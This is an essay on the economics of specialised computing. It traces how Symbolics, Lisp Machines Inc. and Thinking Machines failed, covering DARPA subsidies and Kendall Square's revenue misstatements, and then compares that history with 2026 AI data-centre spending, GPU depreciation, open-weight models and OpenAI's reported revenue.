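Tom Knight, who built the first Lisp machines at MIT with Richard Greenblatt, made the case for them in a 1979 master's thesis. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues on the company's failure, summarises his argument. The best alternative was the PDP-10, a large DEC computer that many people shared, but it could not address enough memory. A Lisp list is a chain of links, each with two addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. The PDP-10 packed both into a 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each. An 18-bit address can reach 262,144 words, or about 1.2 megabytes, so larger programs had to keep swapping data in and out of memory.

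The main Symbolics range, the 3600 family, gave each user about a gigabyte of address space, nearly 900 times as much. Each word held 32 bits of data and a 4-bit tag (Symbolics, 1985). The processor finished most simple Lisp instructions, including the tag check, in a single cycle of about 200 nanoseconds.

The hardware also reduced Lisp's pauses for clearing out unused data. Symbolics's system concentrated on recently created data, most of which programs soon stop using, instead of searching the whole memory each time. The processor had special circuits to support this search. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics for most of the 1980s, said that programs ran faster with the system switched on than with it off.

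Knight compared his machine with the PDP-10 on a short program that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). The program took 16 instructions of 36 bits each on the PDP-10, or 576 bits, and 10 instructions averaging 16 bits on Knight's machine, or 160 bits. The PDP-10's code was 3.6 times as long, mainly because its instructions were longer. Each PDP-10 instruction set aside 18 bits for a full memory address, whereas Knight's machine used much shorter references to nearby data.

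Compact code saved money on memory. Phillips reports that memory cost one or two cents a bit in the mid-1970s, so Knight's version saved $4 to $8. On a program a thousand times as long, the same proportional saving would have been worth $4,000 to $8,000. But the comparison used one tiny program picked by the machine's designer, and the dollar saving shrank as memory got cheaper.

Noftsker claimed that a Lisp programmer would be ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives, but he conceded that a well-written database ran faster on DEC's VAX. Outside Lisp, a Symbolics machine performed about as well as a DEC computer or somewhat better, for perhaps five times the price.

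### How ordinary computers caught up

Programmers found ways to check Lisp's tags quickly on ordinary chips. One method stores every whole number multiplied by four, so its last two binary digits are always 00. Those two digits serve as the tag, and other types of data get 01, 10 or 11. To add 3 and 4, an ordinary processor adds 12 and 16 and gets 28, which stands for 7 and already has the correct tag. The program still has to check that both items are numbers, but this takes only a few fast instructions. If the programmer declares the types in advance, the compiler (the program that translates Lisp into the processor's instructions) can leave out the check.

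In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Weinreb says that Lisp on conventional hardware was "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Meanwhile, Sun, Apollo and other companies had begun to sell general-purpose workstations, which, like Lisp machines, gave each user a whole computer. These companies bought their processors from large chip makers such as Motorola, which could spread the cost of a new design over a huge number of customers. Symbolics designed its own processors and sold a few thousand machines a year at most.

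In 1988 a system in the 3600 family cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Suns that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000, and they could also run the growing stock of software for Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers shared. A company that bought one could use it for other work if its AI project failed.

A specialised machine can lose such a race while it still has a technical lead. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a workstation of the same price. If the Lisp machine improves by 20 percent a year and the workstation by 50 percent, the lead shrinks by a fifth each year and disappears after about six years. Until then, the Lisp machine is the best Lisp computer for the money, but customers who don't need the extra speed will have left much earlier because they also want the other software.

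### Symbolics in numbers

Symbolics earned most of its money from hardware. Its revenue from services, mainly training and consulting, doubled in two years, but this made up for only 28 percent of the fall in product sales.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
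| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. With prices falling about 19 percent a year, the company had to sell 23 percent more machines each year to keep its revenue level. Product revenue fell by 19 percent in fiscal 1987, as it would have if prices had followed the average trend and Symbolics had sold the same number of machines as the year before. In fiscal 1988 it fell by 32 percent, so by then Symbolics was probably also selling fewer machines.

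Owners of older machines lost even more than these prices suggest, because the new ones were also better. Texas Instruments (TI) introduced its Explorer Lisp machine in 1984 at about $40,000. According to the May 1988 article that Horton reproduces, TI's new microExplorer was about two and a half times as fast and cost $15,000 to $25,000. Replacing the Explorer's computing power in 1988 therefore cost the equivalent of $6,000 to $10,000. By this measure, the Explorer had lost at least three quarters of its value in four years, even compared with another Lisp machine.

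In 1986, just before its sales fell, Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles, expecting to need the space. It didn't, and it couldn't find tenants because there was a glut of offices. If prices had kept falling by 19 percent a year, a $40,000 machine would have sold for about $5,000 when the leases ran out.

Accounts differ on when Symbolics went public and when it went bankrupt. Phillips, following Harvey Newquist's history of the industry, says it went public in November 1984 and filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. Graylin and colleagues say that it "incorporated in 1985" and went bankrupt a few years after a change of management in early 1988. Phillips's dates are more likely to be right, because they are specific and because 1985 can't be the year of incorporation in the usual sense, as the company had been raising money from investors since the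 early 1980s. Weinreb also read her chapter and endorsed its account of events, though he had left Symbolics in 1988, before the bankruptcy.

### Two rivals

Greenblatt's company, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), built its early computers by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. TI bought a quarter of the company that year. LMI's sales reached $10 million in 1984, but TI grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and became a competitor. TI soon won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory, at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match.

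By November 1985 LMI had raised $40 million, four times its 1984 sales. It raised the last $18.1 million in 1985, when it was losing market share to Symbolics and had not made a profit since 1980. It filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. LMI had created software for controlling factories to help sell its computer, but the software was worth more than the computer. A group that had written it left in 1986 to form Gensym, which had annual revenue of about $35 million in the late 1990s.

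TI had far more money and manufacturing experience, and in 1985 it signed a three-year contract to sell $42 million of Explorers to the computer company Sperry, equal to half of that year's Lisp hardware market. But TI's automation and AI business lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer, which Tech Monitor presumed was LMI, had gone bankrupt. TI stopped selling the Explorer in early 1991.

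### Four explanations, and what an investor could see in 1985

Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management. The company spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987, and its engineers chose much of the work themselves. They designed their own monitors and laser printers because they didn't consider other companies' products elegant enough. The 3600 arrived about a year late and a later series about two years late. Customers who wanted only the company's excellent software had to buy an expensive computer with it. Directors trying to cut costs made things worse by stopping a project with Intel to run Lisp programs on cheap processors. That project might have given the company a future without its own hardware.

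Better managers would probably have kept Symbolics alive for longer, but they would have struggled to save the Lisp machine market. TI, a competent manufacturer, left too, as did Xerox, whose Lisp machines cost only $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985. Those prices were close to what Sun charged three years later, so high prices can't be the whole explanation. Buyers could also use a Sun for many more things.

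A third explanation is that Lisp machines had a small market and filled it. Newquist counted about 7,000 of them worldwide in 1988 and wondered whether there were that many experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls this "hyperbole", but he agrees that Symbolics failed to reach the larger group who would have used the machines to run finished programs. Symbolics had hoped that software companies would write products for its computers, but only ICAD, a maker of computer-aided design software, did.

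Even without a competitor, a small market for durable machines can produce a boom and a slump. Sales of Lisp machines were $200 million in 1986, according to the Phillips figures. At an average price of $60,000, that would be about 3,300 machines a year. Suppose there were 7,000 possible users and each replaced their machine every five years. Once they had all bought their first machine, the industry would sell only replacements, about 1,400 a year, which is less than half as many.

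The fourth explanation is lost defence money. Graylin and colleagues say that researchers bought many of the machines with funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles, and that sales suffered when it ended. Weinreb disputes this and says the money came from DARPA. The dates fit his account better, since Reagan announced the plan only in 1983, after Symbolics had started selling computers, and it continued into the 1990s. DARPA's bulk purchases of Lisp machines came to just over $15 million over eight years, too little to explain a $46 million fall in annual product revenue. But researchers also bought machines with DARPA grants, and the loss of those grants probably deepened the slump without causing it.

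Cheap general-purpose hardware explains the most, because it accounts for the failure of all four main manufacturers. A careful investor could have foreseen this in 1985. The Symbolics summary from that October credits efficient compilers as well as special hardware with ending Lisp's reputation for slowness. It also praises Common Lisp, a new standard version of the language that nine of the company's technical staff had helped define. A standard makes it easier to move programs to another manufacturer's computer. The Symbolics machine contained a Motorola 68000 processor for minor tasks, and Sun was building whole workstations around chips from that family.

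The limits of the market were harder to see, but an investor could have asked how many people programmed in Lisp for a living and how many of them already had a machine. An investor would have had to make similar enquiries to learn what part government grants played. Some of the management problems were public by then, but they would have been easy to excuse in a company whose sales were growing so fast.

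Sales growth was therefore a poor signal. It didn't separate first purchases from lasting demand, and some buyers had little idea what to do with the machines. Phillips also reports that in 1984 Symbolics shipped computers that did not yet work so that it could record the sales, then repaired them later. Technical superiority was a more accurate signal, because the best Lisp machines outperformed workstations even in 1988, but people were wrong to assume that customers would keep paying for it.

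Funding a Lisp machine company in 1981 was a reasonable bet given what people could know at the time, since good workstations did not exist. LMI's last $18 million looks much more like misallocation. The investors who provided it were backing a company that had never done well, in a market with a stronger leader, a richer new competitor and cheaper substitutes on the way.

### How much AI data centres cost

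*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, about three times what they spent in 2024. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion. These totals include warehouses and other projects, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

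A data centre's building and electricity supply can serve several generations of computers. But the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment. If AI took as long as railways or electricity to show its full value, most of this year's chips would be scrap before the public benefited much from them.

### How long an AI chip stays useful

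AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud business retired one Nvidia model after nine years and Microsoft's retired another after eight, while the chips still worked. (A GPU is the type of processor that most AI data centres use.) The annual failure rate of 9 percent often quoted for Nvidia's H100 is based on interruptions to a training run in which Meta used 16,384 of them. Those interruptions included memory errors, most of which a restart fixes. At an American supercomputing centre with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, staff replaced six chips in all. That is 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the H100s a year, although six is a small number to rely on.

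An old chip can work perfectly and still earn too little, as the Explorer did. It is worth running as long as customers will pay more for its output than its electricity and upkeep cost. That depends on what newer chips can do and how scarce they are.

AI chips are scarce at the moment. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the rent for an H100 had risen by 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 an hour, because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. The four-year-old H100 still earned about half as much as Nvidia's more recent B200. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave $2.74 for actual deals and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. At $2.74, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in $24,000, before the cost of electricity, staff and the building.

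These rents are good evidence that a four-year-old chip is useful during a shortage, but much weaker evidence of what it would be worth in a downturn. If AI companies cut their orders, the newest chips would become easier to rent, and H100 owners would have to lower their prices to compete. Similarly, a Lisp machine owner in 1985 could not have predicted what the machine would be worth in 1988 from how hard it was to get one.

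### What a shorter life does to profits

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Spreading the cost over eight years instead of four would cut the yearly expense from $10,000 to $5,000, so profits would look better even though nothing real had changed.

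The same arithmetic matters a great deal at current spending levels. The middle of this year's forecasts is $730 billion, and if two thirds of that goes on equipment, the four companies will spend about $487 billion on it in 2026.

| Expected life | Yearly cost of a $40,000 chip | Yearly cost of $487 billion of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6,667 | $81 billion |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $97 billion |
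| 4 years | $10,000 | $122 billion |
| 3 years | $13,333 | $162 billion |

Depreciating a single year's purchases over three years instead of six would add $81 billion a year to costs. In June Wallstreetcn put the four companies' total depreciation, including on earlier purchases, at about $116 billion a year.

Companies used to assume a server would last three or four years, and now assume five or six. The investor Michael Burry calls this a common type of fraud and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

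Cooper (2026), an accounting analyst, finds the longer lives reasonable in the commentary *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Companies use equipment differently, so they can honestly assume different lives for the same chip. In early 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its figure for most servers to five and a half years. A company that assumes too long a life also has to correct the error in its accounts eventually, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

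Cooper is more worried about when investors find out, because accounting rules apply a new estimate only to future years. Suppose a company expects the $40,000 chip to last six years and charges $6,667 in each of the first two. If it then realises that the chip will last only four years, it has to charge the remaining $26,667 over two years, so the yearly cost doubles to $13,333. The company does not go back and correct the healthy-looking profits it reported in the first two years.

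American rules also let a company depreciate parts that age at different speeds over one average life. For example, a company might buy $60,000 of chips that last five years and $40,000 of cooling and wiring that lasts fifteen. Depreciating them separately would add $14,667 a year to its expenses for the first five years, while depreciating them together over their average life of nine years would add only $11,111. Reported profits can therefore be too high in the early years of a boom even if every estimate is honest.

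The evidence on failures and retirements makes Burry's accusation of fraud hard to support. But Rajgopal points out that a chip's survival doesn't show that buying it was a good investment. A company can depreciate its chips sensibly and still earn less from them than its investors could have earned elsewhere. It may also have to keep buying new ones because competitors with cheaper computing power can undercut it.

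### Debt and leases

The largest technology companies can survive a bad purchase more easily than Symbolics could, because most of their profits come from other businesses. But they are starting to strain their finances. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) describes cloud companies that have customer orders for computing power into 2028 but now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Microsoft was issuing bonds. Alphabet had borrowed about $85 billion in the year to June, by Wallstreetcn's account, and planned to raise about $80 billion more by selling shares.

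A loan becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than the equipment it pays for. Suppose a company borrows $40,000 for ten years to buy a chip that earns good money for five years. The company repays an equal part of the loan each year, so it still owes $20,000 when the chip stops earning. If demand is strong, it can borrow again for a new chip, but in a slump it has the debt and no income to repay it with.

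Leases work in a similar way. A company that rents a data centre for fifteen years and replaces its chips every five will need three sets. If its customers leave after the first set wears out, it still owes ten years of rent on a building it no longer needs. Symbolics had the same problem with ordinary offices, and a specialised building far from any city could be even harder to sublet. This is one reason to take Sharma's warning about off-balance-sheet liabilities seriously.

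### Open-weight models as the new workstation

Lisp machines lost to a cheaper kind of computer, but frontier AI companies may be more exposed to cheaper open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own or rented chips. They are usually somewhat worse than the best closed models, which customers can reach only through the companies that control them.

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. If an attempt with Opus costs $1, a customer could try Ergo first for 10 cents and use Opus only for the 35 percent of tasks that Ergo fails, for an average of 45 cents a task. This assumes the customer can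 spot the failures cheaply, which is easier with code than with most other work.

Ergo is not the strongest open-weight model either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability.

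The resemblance to the 1980s is close. A frontier company charges a high price for the best product, while cheaper models become good enough for most purposes, as Furman pointed out. Like Symbolics, the company can keep its technical lead but still lose much of its market. But a frontier company can cut its prices or sell a smaller model far more easily than Symbolics could stop making computers. Some customers will also keep paying for the best model because their work is difficult or mistakes are expensive.

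Chip owners are in a different position from Lisp machine owners, because open-weight models run on the same hardware as closed ones. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models can keep older chips useful for longer. Ornn runs a market in computing power and benefits when people think old chips are valuable, but its argument is sensible, because a customer who switches to a cheaper model still needs a chip to run it on. The danger to data centres is less direct. If frontier companies lose enough revenue to cheaper models, they may be unable to pay for the computing power they have ordered.

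People who reject the comparison with Lisp machines also point out that AI chips have many uses and that very large companies make them. The same chip can train one model, run another or choose advertisements for Meta. Nvidia can spend heavily on each new design because it sells so many chips, much as Motorola could in the 1980s. A cheaper general-purpose processor is therefore unlikely to suddenly replace AI chips the way Sun's workstations replaced Lisp machines.

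A strong manufacturer is less reassuring to someone who already owns its chips. The better Nvidia's next design is, the less its previous one can earn once the shortage ends, just as TI's microExplorer reduced the value of the Explorer. The chips' many uses help a single owner who needs a new customer, but they would help much less if all the owners needed new customers at once, because demand from every other use is far smaller than demand from AI.

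## Who was really paying? Thinking Machines and the quality of revenue

Owners of AI chips depend largely on AI companies to keep paying for them, so it matters whether those companies get their money from people who use their products, from investors or from their own suppliers.

Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, shows how hard it can be to tell commercial demand from government-funded demand. In 1990 it led the market for parallel supercomputers, with sales of about $65 million and a profit of $1 million. But DARPA had been paying for many of its customers' machines, and four years later the company was bankrupt.

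### How the Connection Machine worked

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory. He wanted a computer for AI research that would do a huge number of simple things at once, like a brain. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, the full version of the first model, the CM-1, had 65,536 processors, 16 on each of 4,096 chips. Each processor handled one binary digit (bit) at a time.

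An ordinary computer controlled the machine by sending every processor the same instruction at the same moment. Suppose each processor holds one short document, and a user wants to count those that mention both oil and Texas:

1. The controlling computer sends out an instruction to look for "oil", and all 65,536 processors search their own documents at once.
2. Each processor that finds the word sets a marker in its memory.
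3. The controlling computer tells the marked processors to look for "Texas". The others ignore the instruction and wait.
4. To count the matches, the processors add their results in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on. Sixteen rounds are enough, whereas a single processor would need 65,535 additions.

The processors that wait in step 3 do nothing useful, so the design suits jobs where most of the data needs the same treatment.

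Processors also had to exchange results. Connecting every chip directly to every other would have taken more than eight million links. Hillis arranged the chips as a hypercube, a cube extended to twelve dimensions. Each chip had a twelve-digit binary number and links to the twelve chips whose numbers differed from its own by one digit. Each step in a message's route changed one digit to match the destination's number, so a message could reach any chip in at most twelve steps, and the machine needed only 24,576 links.

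*Thinking Machines Corporation*, an MIT student paper on the company, describes how researchers used the CM-1 to judge depth by comparing two camera images, improve circuit designs, and simulate flowing liquids as a grid of simple cells. All of these tasks involve processing many small pieces of data in similar ways.

The CM-1 was a poor choice for most other work. Each processor had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 characters, so the documents in the example would have to be very short. Gerard Salton, a Cornell professor who tried to search text with it, reported "horrible" results. Scientists wrote their programs in Fortran, which the CM-1 couldn't run. It also couldn't do floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of calculating with very large, very small and fractional numbers. Craig Stanfill, one of the company's own engineers, concluded that the machine was "a toy" for many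 of its intended uses.

### From the CM-1 to the CM-5

Hillis founded the company in May 1983 with his adviser Marvin Minsky and Sheryl Handler, who ran it. They had no business plan. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, reports that they raised $16 million from William Paley, founder of the broadcaster CBS, and others. DARPA added a contract worth about $4.5 million in 1984. Gilliam breaks this down into $3 million for a prototype with 16,000 processors and a $1.65 million option for the full machine. The company finished the prototype in May 1985, more than a month early, and the full machine by the end of the year.

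A CM-1 cost about $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Taubes counts seven sales, most of them subsidised by DARPA. Gilliam counts about twelve by 1987, with DARPA buying half of them for its researchers. On either count, hardly any customers chose the machine and paid the full price themselves.

The CM-2 fixed the most obvious faults. It ran Fortran and had 2,048 floating-point units, one for every 32 of the original processors. (Taubes dates it to April 1986, but the student paper's April 1987 is more likely, since the CM-1 had only gone on sale in the spring of 1986.) Many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point units and ignored the 65,536 small bit processors, which the founders had built the company around. The bit processors were also slowing that work down. For a later version, the CM-200, engineers rewrote the software to "get the bit processors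 out of the way", and it ran three to five times faster.

By then, other manufacturers were building parallel computers from a smaller number of powerful, cheap, standard microprocessors. Hillis chose a similar design for the CM-5 after 18 months of argument inside the company. When Thinking Machines announced the machine in October 1991, it was slower than the CM-2, partly because the chips it needed weren't ready.

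### What DARPA paid for

In August 1991 the Wall Street Journal revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, in some cases paying the whole price. Taubes put the subsidies at $55 million, or 20 percent of Thinking Machines' revenue up to then.

According to a Tech Monitor report from the time, a research institute that chose a computer from a favoured company could get it at a reduced price or free, and the purchase went through faster. The favoured companies were Thinking Machines, Intel and Tera, which was a long way from shipping its first computer. An institute that preferred a machine from another company, such as nCube or MasPar, had to find the money itself.

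A subsidised sale is weak evidence of what the buyer thinks the machine is worth. Suppose a laboratory thinks a $5 million Connection Machine is worth $1 million to it, and a rival's $2 million computer is worth $2.2 million. With its own money, it would buy the rival's computer. But if DARPA pays $4.5 million towards the Connection Machine, the laboratory can get $1 million of value for $500,000, so it buys that instead. Thinking Machines then records a $5 million sale to a customer that would otherwise have bought from its rival.

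Subsidies probably made up more than 20 percent of Thinking Machines' revenue. If the $55 million in subsidies was a fifth of the total, the company must have taken in $275 million by August 1991. It took in $110 million in 1989 and 1990 together, so the other $165 million would have had to come from its smaller early years and the first part of 1991. Revenue of $50 million before 1989 and $40 million in the first part of 1991 seems more plausible. That would make the total $200 million and the subsidies 27.5 percent of it.

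Thinking Machines also received public money beyond the subsidies. DARPA bought machines for its own contractors, gave the company $3.8 million from 1986 to develop uses for them, and later awarded it $12 million towards a much faster computer. Many other customers were universities or government laboratories. Gilliam reports that only a tenth of the 125 machines the company ever sold went to commercial buyers.

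### The 1989 profit without the subsidy

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. Nobody has published DARPA's subsidy for that year alone, but if it was the average 20 percent of revenue, it came to $9 million. Without that money and with the same costs, the company would have lost $8.3 million.

But a company that sells fewer computers also builds fewer, so the last column of this table assumes that it would have saved 40 percent of the lost revenue in manufacturing costs.

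| Subsidy as a share of 1989 revenue | Revenue lost without it | Result if costs stayed the same | Result with lower manufacturing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.7 million profit | $0.7 million profit |
| 10% | $4.5 million | $3.8 million loss | $2.0 million loss |
| 20% | $9.0 million | $8.3 million loss | $4.7 million loss |
| 30% | $13.5 million | $12.8 million loss | $7.4 million loss |

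Even on the more generous assumption, losing $1.2 million of subsidy, about a quarter of the price of one CM-1, would have wiped out the profit. The effect could be smaller if some laboratories would have found the money elsewhere, or larger because the company might also have lost the customer's share of sales that DARPA only partly funded.

Handler treated the profit as a reason to expand. She signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, or about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 across the street. At Lotus's rate, the same space would have cost $1.3 million a year. The difference of $4.7 million was almost seven times the company's annual profit. The company also hired another 120 people.

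The Bush administration, embarrassed by the newspaper's story, ended the special treatment. In 1992 Thinking Machines lost $17 million, and it began to lay off staff. It filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994, still owing $36 million in future rent. (Gilliam puts the bankruptcy in late 1993, but Taubes wrote within a year of it and his date is the usual one.)

### Kendall Square Research

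Henry Burkhardt, who founded the rival company Kendall Square Research, was a sharp critic of DARPA's favouritism. "Vendors handed money by the government have no interest in solving customers' problems," he told Taubes. But his company was soon reporting sales to customers who had no money to pay.

The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Thomas J. MacCormack* (1996), a settled case against the manager who handled Kendall Square's contracts. Many of the company's customers were universities and research institutes that relied on outside funding. Some got side letters promising that they wouldn't have to pay if the funding didn't arrive. In December 1992 MacCormack wrote one to a company called Expersoft, making $650,000 of its $1.15 million purchase depend on a government grant. An institute at Caltech ordered a computer on the written condition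 that it owed nothing if its director failed to raise the money. Kendall Square counted $1.38 million from that order as revenue in the first half of 1993. It never received the conditional payments from either customer.

In its first corrections, Kendall Square cut its 1992 product revenue from $20.5 million to $16.3 million and took $14 million off its revenue for the first half of 1993, Tech Monitor reported. It had originally reported revenue of $24.7 million and a profit of $1.3 million for that half. It now expected revenue of about $10.6 million for the first nine months and a substantial loss, according to a later Tech Monitor report. By the SEC's account, the company eventually reversed about half the revenue it had reported for those 18 months.

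Its shares fell from about $24 in October 1993 to $4.38 the following March, and then to almost nothing. In a separate lawsuit, the SEC (1996) accused Burkhardt and two other executives of misleading the auditors and of selling shares while they knew the company's true financial position. Burkhardt paid $1.1 million and accepted a ten-year ban from running public companies, without admitting or denying the charges.

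Thinking Machines did nothing like this. DARPA paid for its machines, and they arrived. But in both cases, someone looking at the sales figures would have overestimated how many customers were able and willing to pay for a parallel computer. Kendall Square's auditors could have found the problem if they had seen every document, but even honest accounts would not have shown the weakness of Thinking Machines' revenue unless they listed who had paid for each computer.

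### Bad management, the Cold War or successful research

Taubes rejects the usual explanation for Thinking Machines' failure, that the end of the Cold War had cut the science budgets it depended on, and the budgets support him. DARPA and the Bush administration responded to the end of the Cold War with a new programme for high-performance computing, aimed at scientific problems such as climate and protein folding. Congress's auditors put its cost at $800 million in fiscal 1993, of which DARPA had $275 million, the largest share of any agency (GAO, *High Performance Computing*, 1993). In October 1994, two months after the bankruptcy, the HPCC Program (1994) told Congress that its research centres were running more than 100 large parallel systems. Its managers had reason to report success, but a count of installed computers is fairly easy to check. Government demand had survived, but Thinking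 Machines could no longer rely on winning that business.

Gilliam notes that the Bush administration was hostile to anything that looked like industrial policy, which made DARPA's help hard to defend once it became public. Thinking Machines lost one agency's support because of a scandal, which is a different risk from a general cut in spending.

Taubes blames the managers. They designed the first machine for AI researchers who couldn't afford it, hesitated over a promising market in searching company databases, and turned down mergers and a sale of shares in 1990, when they could have got a good price. Handler had a marble archway installed while the company was losing money. Fishman, the last chief executive before the bankruptcy, thought the company had been three years ahead of everyone else in 1989 and wasted its lead.

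Some of this account comes from people who had lost arguments inside the company. Taubes writes that the research director, Howard Resnikoff, pressed for a flexible machine that could solve practical problems, and that Hillis and Handler overruled him in favour of AI. In the student paper, Resnikoff wanted to stay with AI, while Handler wanted a broader market. Resnikoff may have argued for both at different times, but the story that his colleagues ignored his practical advice looks too simple.

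Better managers would also have faced the same cheap microprocessors. Kendall Square went bankrupt under different managers, and another early maker, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, had left the business by 1991. The high rent doesn't explain why Thinking Machines went from a $1 million profit in 1990 to a $17 million loss in 1992, because it paid that rent in both years. The subsidies averaged very roughly $10 million a year from 1986, so losing them could account for about half of the change. The weak reception of the CM-5 probably explains much of the rest.

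Gilliam judges the investment much more kindly, by what DARPA wanted from it. The ILLIAC IV, an earlier DARPA-funded parallel computer, cost $31 million instead of the planned $8 million, arrived with a quarter of its intended processors and reached a twentieth of its target speed. Its designers had tried to invent most of its components at once. Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's computer designs in the 1980s, therefore told his contractors to introduce one new technology at a time. Thinking Machines followed this advice, met its early deadlines and showed that a computer with tens of thousands of processors could work. Gilliam thinks the company's mistake was to take money from private investors, who wanted profits, as well as from DARPA, which wanted progress.

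That is a good defence of the first contract, which bought a clear answer to an open question for less than $5 million. The $55 million is harder to defend. DARPA could reasonably pay to put new machines in laboratories so that researchers would learn to program them, but it didn't have to make that help conditional on buying from a favoured company. The condition weakened competitors and gave Thinking Machines reason to think it could manage without ordinary customers. Lewis Tucker, one of its research directors, said that the company's job was "to build an interesting machine", not to work out the profit.

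DARPA also learned less than it could have about how useful the computers were. In 1993 GAO auditors warned that the agency would probably miss its goal of a thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996 unless it put more effort into system software. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had also asked the GAO to examine how DARPA distributed computers to research sites.

### Official orders, peak speed and prestige

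DARPA's first contract was good evidence that the technology might work, because Squires had compared many proposals and knew the field. Its later orders were much weaker evidence of a market, because the agency was helping to create sales for a company it had already backed. Ten more orders added little to the evidence from the first. An investor in 1990 could have asked each customer what it had paid from its own budget and whether it would buy a second machine at full price.

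Peak speed was a worse signal. It is roughly the speed of one processor multiplied by the number of processors, which assumes that every processor is always busy. Hillis claimed that the CM-5 had the highest theoretical peak of any supercomputer if a customer bought enough processors. The same is true of any design that lets customers keep adding them.

How much a parallel computer speeds up a job depends on how much of the job it can accelerate. Suppose a calculation takes 100 hours, and a parallel computer can do 90 hours of that work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other 10 hours remain. The customer gets the answer about ten times sooner, and may have to spend months rewriting the program first.

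Investors could infer almost nothing about Thinking Machines' sales from its prestige. Foreign trade delegations visited the company to see the best of American business, and Steven Spielberg put a Connection Machine in *Jurassic Park*. Fame helped the company recruit excellent researchers, but many of them preferred scientific problems to business ones, which steered the company away from paying customers.

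### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The leading AI companies have far more paying customers than Thinking Machines ever had, but their revenue is hard to interpret. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. OpenAI disputes that growth has slowed and describes itself as "rapidly growing".

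Annualised revenue usually means a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so in a growing company it is higher than the revenue of any year so far. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) put OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. A higher annualised figure could also be correct. If sales were $2.6 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.1 billion in September, they would total $10 billion, but September's sales multiplied by twelve would be about $49 billion.

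OpenAI's method involves more guesswork than that. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company combines money from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number.

In September a much higher figure of $70 billion was widely reported. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) explained that someone had adjusted the figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Shares in AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although OpenAI had no less money than before.

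When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, the cloud company might keep $16 and pass $84 on to the AI company. The AI company can record revenue of $100 and a cost of $16, or revenue of $84. Its profit is the same either way.

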